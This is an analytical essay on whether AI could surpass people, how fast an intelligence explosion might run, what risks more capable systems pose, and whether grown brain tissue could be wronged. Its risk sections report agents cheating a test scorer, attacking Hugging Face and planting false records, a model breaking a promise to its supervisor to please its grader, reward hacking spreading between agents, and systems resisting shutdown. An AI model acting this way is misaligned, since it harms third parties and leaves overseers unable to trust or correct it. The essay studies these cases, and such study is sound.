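Machines already exceed human capacity at particular tasks. Chess was an early case. A more recent one is predicting a hurricane's path five days ahead, where machines outperform a team of professionals, not just individuals.

Whole fields are harder to judge because each is a mixture of tasks. The best models now solve hard, clearly stated mathematical problems better than any living mathematician, including some that the entire profession had failed to solve for over a century. Solving those exceeds the "superhuman" level on Morris and colleagues' scale, which only requires a system to outperform every individual. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain why an answer is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person chose the approach, and people are still working out what the proof means. Theoretical computer science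 is in a similar position. In programming, models outperform most professionals at well-defined jobs that take up to about a day, but are less dependable on large, vague ones.

Trained networks have not yet passed people in general. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September that people may come to see GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the model scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating work with many steps. Its successor also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a large lead in virtually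 all domains, is even further off. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which is a better description because the model is far above the human level in some areas and below it in others.

This verdict could soon be out of date. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. The best evidence of weakness also comes from publicly available models, while Alpöge used an internal version of Claude that outsiders have not been able to test.

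## Once past the human level, how far and how fast would ability grow?

A system that designed AI better than people do could help to build its successor, which could help to build the next. Ability would then shoot upwards only if each new system sped up research by more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slowed it down. In November 2026 an outside group reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is the best evidence so far that the process has begun, but it doesn't show how long it could continue.

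### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

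The premises don't fully support this conclusion, because a machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even an endless series of improvements could add up to little. If the first successor were 10% better, the next 5% better, the one after that 2.5% better, and so on, the total gain would stay below 22%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, treats the problem as one of reinvestment, in which a system uses its thinking to improve its thinking. The outcome then depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

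### A simple model

A few lines of arithmetic show what an explosion requires. Measure ability by the pace of research, so that a system with twice the ability does twice as much research per month. Suppose that each doubling of ability takes k times as much research as the doubling before it. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, doubling number n takes

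Tₙ = 12 × (k/2)ⁿ⁻¹ months

With k = 1.5, the doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. Any number of doublings therefore takes less than 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months in total. Taken literally, the model implies infinite ability in four years, so it has to fail at some point before then. With k = 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and growth keeps slowing. The dividing line is k = 2, where every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential.

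Some work, such as training runs, experiments and building chip factories, cannot go faster however clever the researcher is. Suppose 3 of the first 12 months are fixed in this way, and only the other 9 shrink or grow with k. With k = 1.5, the first three doublings now take 12, 9.75 and about 8.1 months, and later ones approach a minimum of 3 months each.

| Assumptions | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
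|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75 | 45 months |
| k = 1.5, with a 3-month floor | 12, 9.75, 8.1 | 64 months |
| k = 2 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| k = 3 | 12, 18, 27 | 113 years |

A short minimum doubling time removes the infinity, but most people would still call the growth an explosion, since doubling every three months is a sixteenfold increase each year. A long minimum slows growth much more. If every doubling needed a new generation of chip factories that took two years to build, ten doublings would take at least 20 years, whatever the value of k.

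### How much harder does each step get?

The longest useful record of k comes from computer chips. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic study which found that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip went on doubling about every two years, but only because the industry put far more people and money into each doubling. Spread over 21.5 doublings, an 18-fold rise gives

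k = 18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.144

Each doubling of transistors therefore took about 14% more research than the last, which is far below the dividing line. But doubling the number of transistors does not double research ability. If that takes m doublings of transistors, then k for ability is 1.144 to the power m, which reaches 2 when m is a little over five. On these figures, better chips could drive an explosion only if doubling the pace of research took no more than about 36 times as many transistors. We can't tell from the historical record whether this condition would hold, because people did nearly all of the research in those decades.

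Other fields look worse. Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. This decline doesn't translate in any obvious way into a value of k, but it suggests that research can become much harder within one working lifetime.

AI software matters more here than chips or drugs, and its k is the hardest to estimate. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of tasks AI models can complete was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. A k below 2 would make growth speed up, but so would adding more resources, which developers have done. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. *METR Time Horizons*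 predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing and could no longer expand so quickly.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It used a combined index of benchmark scores, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which METR considers very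 uncertain. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have made the index rise about 1.7 times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own previous research on how badly people judge such gains.

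Both numbers could be roughly right. If AI makes 45% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 55%, the whole job goes 1.7 times as fast. Making that 45% instantaneous would raise the total only to 1.8 times. In that case, better AI help with the same tasks would add little speed, and most further acceleration would have to come from AI taking over tasks that people still do.

People still make the most important contributions to model training. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he describes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions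 by itself, but that development could accelerate further by default.

This is the most direct evidence available, but it has a serious gap. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving competitors a road map. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the cuts include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis bears most directly on k. METR says it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing or data, but it also says its view changed several times and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

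The index has weaknesses. It covers tasks with easily checked answers, where models do best, and METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. However, METR had not hoped to find a substantial acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not predicted one. METR is also funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that they give it free access to their models for its work.

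Could AI take over the rest of AI research? The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research resembles mathematics because its results are easy to check. A researcher can measure how well a new network predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, answers that most of the work is inventing a measure that a model cannot game. Wu has a point, since a lower loss on text does not reveal which skills a network has gained. But much of the research consists of improving scores on existing measures. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and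 synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without experts in other subjects.

### Growth that flattens

Thorstad accepts that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, and doubts only that their ability would then grow explosively for long. In Bostrom's model of an explosion, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Those figures correspond to a k of about 1.17 with no floor. Thorstad thinks claims of such growth need very strong evidence, and compares them to a 1960 forecast that extended the trend in world population and predicted an infinite number of people in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

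Much of Thorstad's case rests on ideas becoming harder to find, like fish in a pond that is never restocked. The easy ones go first, and a better angler does not change what is left. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but the model already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. When k is above 1, each doubling takes more research than the last, but growth still speeds up as long as k is below 2.

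The objection is stronger if k rises as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose k is 1.5 for the second doubling and rises by 0.1 for each one after that. The first six doublings then take 12, 9, 7.2, 6.1, 5.5 and 5.2 months. The seventh takes as long as the sixth, and each later one takes longer than the one before. Ability never becomes infinite, and growth eventually fades, but the first six doublings increase ability 64-fold in under four years. Thorstad's argument works well against endless growth, but much less well against a burst that ends far above the human level.

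Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is the pace of AI research, and chess ratings are little help in predicting that.

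Bottlenecks could limit how fast ability grows. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. For AI, the slow part is probably hardware. The 1,000-fold growth in computing drew on existing manufacturing capacity. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making chips for AI. Second Thoughts predicts that some of these advantages will run out. After that, adding more computing will require new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

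Those who expect an explosion mostly accept this but reply that it could happen in software alone. A fixed stock of chips can do more if the algorithms improve, and METR's finding that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute offers some support for this. But researchers test algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. If computing stayed fixed while AI researchers became a thousand times as productive, they would soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments. Better judgement about which experiments to run would reduce the wait, but it is unclear by how much.

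### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, now known for the ARC-AGI tests, made a different case in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

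Chollet held that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small and orderly share of those problems. For example, Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next toss of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

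(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 for another head. It starts with no information about the coin, but soon predicts nearly as well as someone who was told the bias, and it loses very little when the coin is fair. It seems right that a method can be general enough to be useful almost everywhere without beating chance in every imaginable universe.

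Chollet mainly argued that a mind develops only through a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not acquire normal human abilities, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have done modern physics. He concluded that making a brain better would achieve little unless its environment also improved. Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience but saw no reason why it must need decades. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from nothing by playing against itself, and within three days it had surpassed everything people had discovered about the game.

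Go is a favourable example because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play it millions of times. AI research is fairly similar, since its experiments also run on computers, but a medical trial that follows patients for five years cannot be finished sooner. Chollet's argument is therefore a weak objection to rapid growth in the ability to design AI, but a stronger one to the idea that every other ability would grow as fast.

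Chollet also observed that science already improves itself, since better tools help scientists make better tools, yet it advances at a steady pace while the effort put into it keeps growing. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this for recent decades, but replied that it reflects the limits of people, who pass on knowledge slowly and have to educate each generation from the beginning. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Adding more minds that communicate poorly brings little, whereas digital systems can copy what one of them has learned. That is a plausible reason for AI research to speed up more than human science did. Copying would not make ideas easier to find, however, and even Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast.

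### What forecasters expect

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks AI will match the best experts in every other field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but shortened the forecast because of METR's report and AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked.

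Two weeks later Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

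Erdil traces the disagreement to the software-only version of the argument, which holds that AI could keep improving through many factors of ten on a fixed pool of chips and data, fitting ten years of progress into perhaps six months. In the simple model, Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that k stays well below 2 for a long time and that the floor is low. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for that much confidence.

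Not everyone accepts that the process is close. Naam, who argued that task-length charts exaggerate what models do in practice, made the sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). METR's findings, published six weeks later, weaken the claim that nothing unusual is happening, though a doubling of speed is still far from an explosion.

Erdil's 20% seems easier to defend than Kokotajlo's figure, because the public evidence covers about a year at one company and does not determine k. But recent forecasts about AI in mathematics gave dates that were decades too late, so a long median is also somewhat suspect. The dates could also be later if governments or companies deliberately slow development.

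### Why living tissue would not explode

Good's argument is not specific to silicon, so a superhuman brain grown in a laboratory could in principle also design its successor. The first obstacle is that it would have to surpass people at neuroscience and tissue engineering, whereas present neural cultures learn to steer towards food on a small grid.

If someone overcame this, the floor in the model would be biological. Neurons take months to mature, and the largest study of learning in neural cultures let them grow for 90 days. If each doubling of ability required one new generation of tissue, a 90-day floor would allow four doublings a year. But cells of that age are comparable with those of a fetus. If each generation needed 20 years to grow and be educated, as a person does, ten doublings would take at least 200 years, even if the research took no time. Biologists may find ways to speed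 up maturation, as they already have for some cells, but the brains would still need time to be educated.

The other difficulty is that laboratories cannot copy what a piece of tissue has learned. They can share a cell line or a method for growing tissue, which would spread an improvement in design, but each researcher made of tissue would have to be taught separately. A brain emulation would avoid both problems.

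Digital AI could speed up the design of living tissue before the tissue itself became intelligent. The digital system would then be doing the improving, and it could test changes to its own software in hours or weeks, while cells take months to grow.

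## What dangers would a more capable system pose to people?

Many AI researchers worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. People have not lost control of AI in general, but in July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at another company without anyone having asked them to. A very capable system could also do great harm by obeying people who want to commit crimes or seize power.

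### The argument for loss of control

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Capability does not determine goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal.
2. Training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want.
3. Resources and continued operation are useful for most goals.
4. People would find it hard to correct a system that can out-think them.

If these claims are true, developers could build a superhuman system with goals they did not intend, and it would have both a reason and the ability to resist correction. A "goal" here means only a result that the system's behaviour steers towards, so the argument does not depend on consciousness. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith treats this kind of danger as an existential risk, meaning the risk of an event that could destroy humanity's entire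 future.

A chess program illustrates how capability can be independent of goals. If a programmer reverses one sign in it, the same search that found the best move will find the worst one. Understanding what is right does not guarantee doing it, though some philosophers reply that a truly intelligent being would do both. A skilled fraudster, for example, can understand a victim's feelings very well. A better reply is that language models absorb a good deal of human morality from human writing. That makes some goals more likely than others but does not guarantee good ones, so much depends on how training affects a model's goals.

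### Models that side with the grader

During reinforcement learning, a model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that only tries to score well, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could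 finish its programming task by breaking that promise.

| Share of attempts that broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, regardless of what the leaders wanted. It had broken its promise at about the same high rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it honest when it believed honesty would score well.

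Højmark and colleagues checked whether later snapshots simply absorb documents better, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the tendency to follow the grader over users, leaders or an invented European law grew during training. The tendency to follow one of those other authorities over another changed much less, so the shift was specific to the grader.

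This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score over its developers' known wishes. But it comes from one training run of an older model on short programming tasks, and companies give models safety training before release. It is unclear how well that training works on a model that seeks reward. If graders score the safety training too, the model may learn only to look honest when it expects someone to check. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

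### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case so far also began with a scored test, a cybersecurity exercise called ExploitGym that OpenAI gave to tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

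About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had developed a cheat for every task within four hours. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not included that check, so the cheat would have worked from the start.

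In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, apparently because it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours took part. A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes one agent that called the plan malicious and refused.

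This supports the premise about training, because the agents pursued a high score using methods they had been told not to use. It also supports part of the premise about resources, because they gained unauthorized access to computers for a goal as modest as passing a test. But it counts against the premise about self-preservation, because agents often volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, and some crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others.

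People were still able to stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. But agents had planted false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined. The false entries METR found were all small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people, but a more capable system might hide something larger.

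METR's account has important limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could study and could remove confidential information. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR saw no sign that it lied but could not rule this out. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

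### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how much agents influence one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped but did not stop the cheating. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always labeled as rejected.

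Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. After the first round, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Warnings from honest agents kept the later figure to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The problem is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, and no model in the networks cheated on a second problem. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid also tested only one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

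The main lesson for more capable systems is that a developer who tests one copy of a model may learn little about how thousands of copies will behave together, as they would in a collective superintelligence. The experiments do not show whether a behavior like this would extend to actions with much higher stakes than a failed programming test.

### Resources and resistance

A system can have a reason to stay switched on even without a survival instinct. If its goal is to prove a theorem, it can do more with extra computers and nothing once someone turns it off. How strongly this applies depends on the goal. A program that translates one page and stops has little use for a data centre, but a system that plans years ahead could use almost unlimited resources.

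Experts disagree about whether advanced systems would pursue goals so single-mindedly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called such single-mindedness a hidden assumption in the argument for catastrophe. A critic quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that it is a conclusion people have carefully argued for. The break-in shows that current agents can be very persistent, but their goal was narrow and their runs lasted days, so it is weak evidence of whether a future system would keep one goal for years.

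A system that understood its overseers better than they understood it would be hard to correct if it resisted. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks such a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was at fault. Christiano also points out that models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

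Overseers do have some advantages, since they can limit a system's access, monitor it with other AI systems and turn off its power. They don't have to be cleverer than the system to do this, just as a prison guard doesn't have to be cleverer than the prisoners. But this works only if the containment holds, and OpenAI's attempt to keep its agents apart failed.

### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The lecture appears in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even the US president is no more able to stop them than an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots with human feedback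 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

An OpenAI board member said that the odds would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He does not expect them to do that, so he hopes the real risk is much lower, but he still considers it exceptionally high. He has no quantitative model and says that any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

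Christiano's warning deserves weight because he has followed the field closely for years, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Infobae also repeats Gizmodo's point that some safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Even if the September estimate was ten times too high, the risk over three years would be 1.5%, far more than anyone accepts from an airline or a nuclear power station.

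### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject treating AI like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people could still govern. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps.

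Some people doubt that intelligence converts easily into power. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* attributes human power to tools, not raw intelligence. This view has some merit, since the most intelligent people rarely run governments and intelligence alone doesn't get a prisoner out of prison. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish says the main disagreement is about the chain of events leading from greater capability to loss of control. If people decide how much access a system gets, they can break that chain.

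But companies already give AI systems tools, including internet access and the ability to run programs. The break-in supports both sides, because the agents gained power that nobody had meant to give them, but an ordinary security measure ended the attack. Slow adoption would not have helped, because the agents were still being tested inside a laboratory. This is a serious gap in the argument that slow adoption limits the danger, since the most capable systems exist inside companies before anyone else can use them.

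Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice is more persuasive. They favour audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and a rule that each system gets only the access its task requires. These measures would make sense whichever side is right about superintelligence. They would also rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted owners, because a failure or abuse by one owner could then affect everyone. A legal review in Jotwell points out that they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and not rules against present harms.

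*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that some people moved towards its view because one new model, GPT-5, was disappointing. One alarming incident does not refute that view either. But AI's recent progress in mathematics and the evidence that training can make models seek high scores make the paper's forecast harder to rely on.

### Harm without a rebellion

An obedient system can be dangerous because it does what its user wants, even if the user wants to cause harm. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that current systems are adept at complex cyberattacks and that stronger ones could help create new weapons. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but a thief who copied the model could try to remove its safeguards and run it privately.

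The same obedience could help a small group seize or keep power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. If machines did most of that work, a government or company could ignore everyone else at far less risk. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition between developers helps prevent a concentration of power. That seems right, but competition also makes it harder for any one company to slow down.

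People could also gradually hand over control to AI. Christiano notes that not using AI is risky when rivals do. A manager who checks every decision may lose business to one who follows the machine's advice immediately. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which even Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI.

Following a system's advice might be sensible each time, because the advice might be better than what people would come up with. The danger is that managers could keep the formal right to overrule the system but no longer understand its plans well enough to know when they should. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. That would be a safeguard if those people had enough time and knowledge to disagree with the system, but much less of one if they only approved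 its decisions.

### Attempts to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing its most capable models that month to work on safety and security.

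On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he presented the delay as a follow-up to his September appeal. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and align its goals more closely with what its developers intend. He says no incident prompted the decision.

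Six weeks is little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. But Amodei writes that the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay shows that a leading company will accept losing some ground to competitors. For the same reason, a much longer delay by one company would probably just let another take the lead.

OpenAI proposed a common limit on the same day. Developers would agree on how capable a system may become relative to people, and would raise the limit as safeguards improved. Before crossing the first threshold, a company would have to show that it could reliably monitor its model. One of the suggested measures of capability is perplexity, which depends on the average loss L in predicting text:

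perplexity = e^L

A lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10. The scaling law's predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla correspond to perplexities of about 7.3 and 7.0. Perplexity is convenient because anyone can calculate it for a given model and text, but companies would have to agree on the text and on how to split it into tokens. It is also a poor guide to danger by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

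Governments have moved more cautiously. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. California passed a law that year requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how capable a system may become. Amodei wants US legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and doubts that good management and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe.

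### Which dangers apply to living tissue?

Brain emulations would raise nearly all the same problems as trained networks, because they would also be files that could run in many copies. Living tissue differs in several ways.

Capability would not determine the goals of living tissue either. Training could go wrong in the same way, since a culture can respond only to the feedback it receives. DishBrain's cells received regular pulses when the paddle hit the ball. If some other activity had produced the same pulses, the cells might have learned that activity instead of the game.

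A superhuman brain in a tank would benefit from continuing to operate, but it would be much easier to stop than a software system. It would depend on people or machines for oxygen and nutrients, and it could not move to another computer or make copies of itself. It could still persuade its keepers to protect it, or write software that acted on its behalf. If engineers connected it to the internet, keeping it in a tank would do little to protect people.

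Tissue would be harder to correct in one respect, because nobody could restore an earlier version if a change went wrong. Researchers could end the experiment but might be unable to correct a bad goal, and ending it could be wrong if the tissue had interests. None of this is a danger now, because today's cultures can learn so little.

### Would human motives be safer?

Some people hope that a brain-like system would be safe because its motives would be human. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that such a system would avoid the problems of alignment and control entirely. The claim covers brain emulations, simplified brain simulations, and people with brain implants or genetically enhanced brains.

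Emulating a person has some appeal because people have thousands of years of experience in judging other people and none in judging an artificial mind. Developers could choose someone with a long record of kindness and good judgement, whereas they cannot be sure what goals training will give a network.

Human motives include ambition, revenge and loyalty to one's own group. Most people with such motives do limited damage because they depend on others, can be punished and are no cleverer than many of those around them. A brain emulation with the same motives that ran thousands of times faster than its rivals would escape most of those limits. Many human rulers have done terrible things with far less power than it would have.

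A system that starts with human motives might not keep them. An emulated person who spent the equivalent of centuries alone in a computer could change a great deal, and adding neurons could change that person further. An organoid or a simplified simulation might never have human motives. Kindness in people depends partly on brain structures, hormones and an upbringing that such a system would lack. The case for expecting human motives is therefore strongest for a faithful emulation of a particular person and weakest for tissue grown in a laboratory.

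The post's solution also depends on building biological superintelligence before artificial general intelligence. One commenter thinks neither brain uploading nor good implants are likely to arrive in time, and recent progress in trained networks makes that hard to dispute.

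## Could the system itself be wronged, and what rules apply to living tissue?

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. A dog has moral status, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. Most scientists think that today's brain organoids feel nothing and so have no interests to harm. But researchers keep making the tissue more like a brain, and the rules for this work set no limit on how large, old or capable it may become.

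### Three grounds for moral status

Sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences, is probably the most widely accepted basis for moral status. In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2020) argue that an organoid would first acquire some moral status when it became conscious, because only then could it suffer. Although the brain has no pain receptors, a conscious organoid might still suffer from having no senses.

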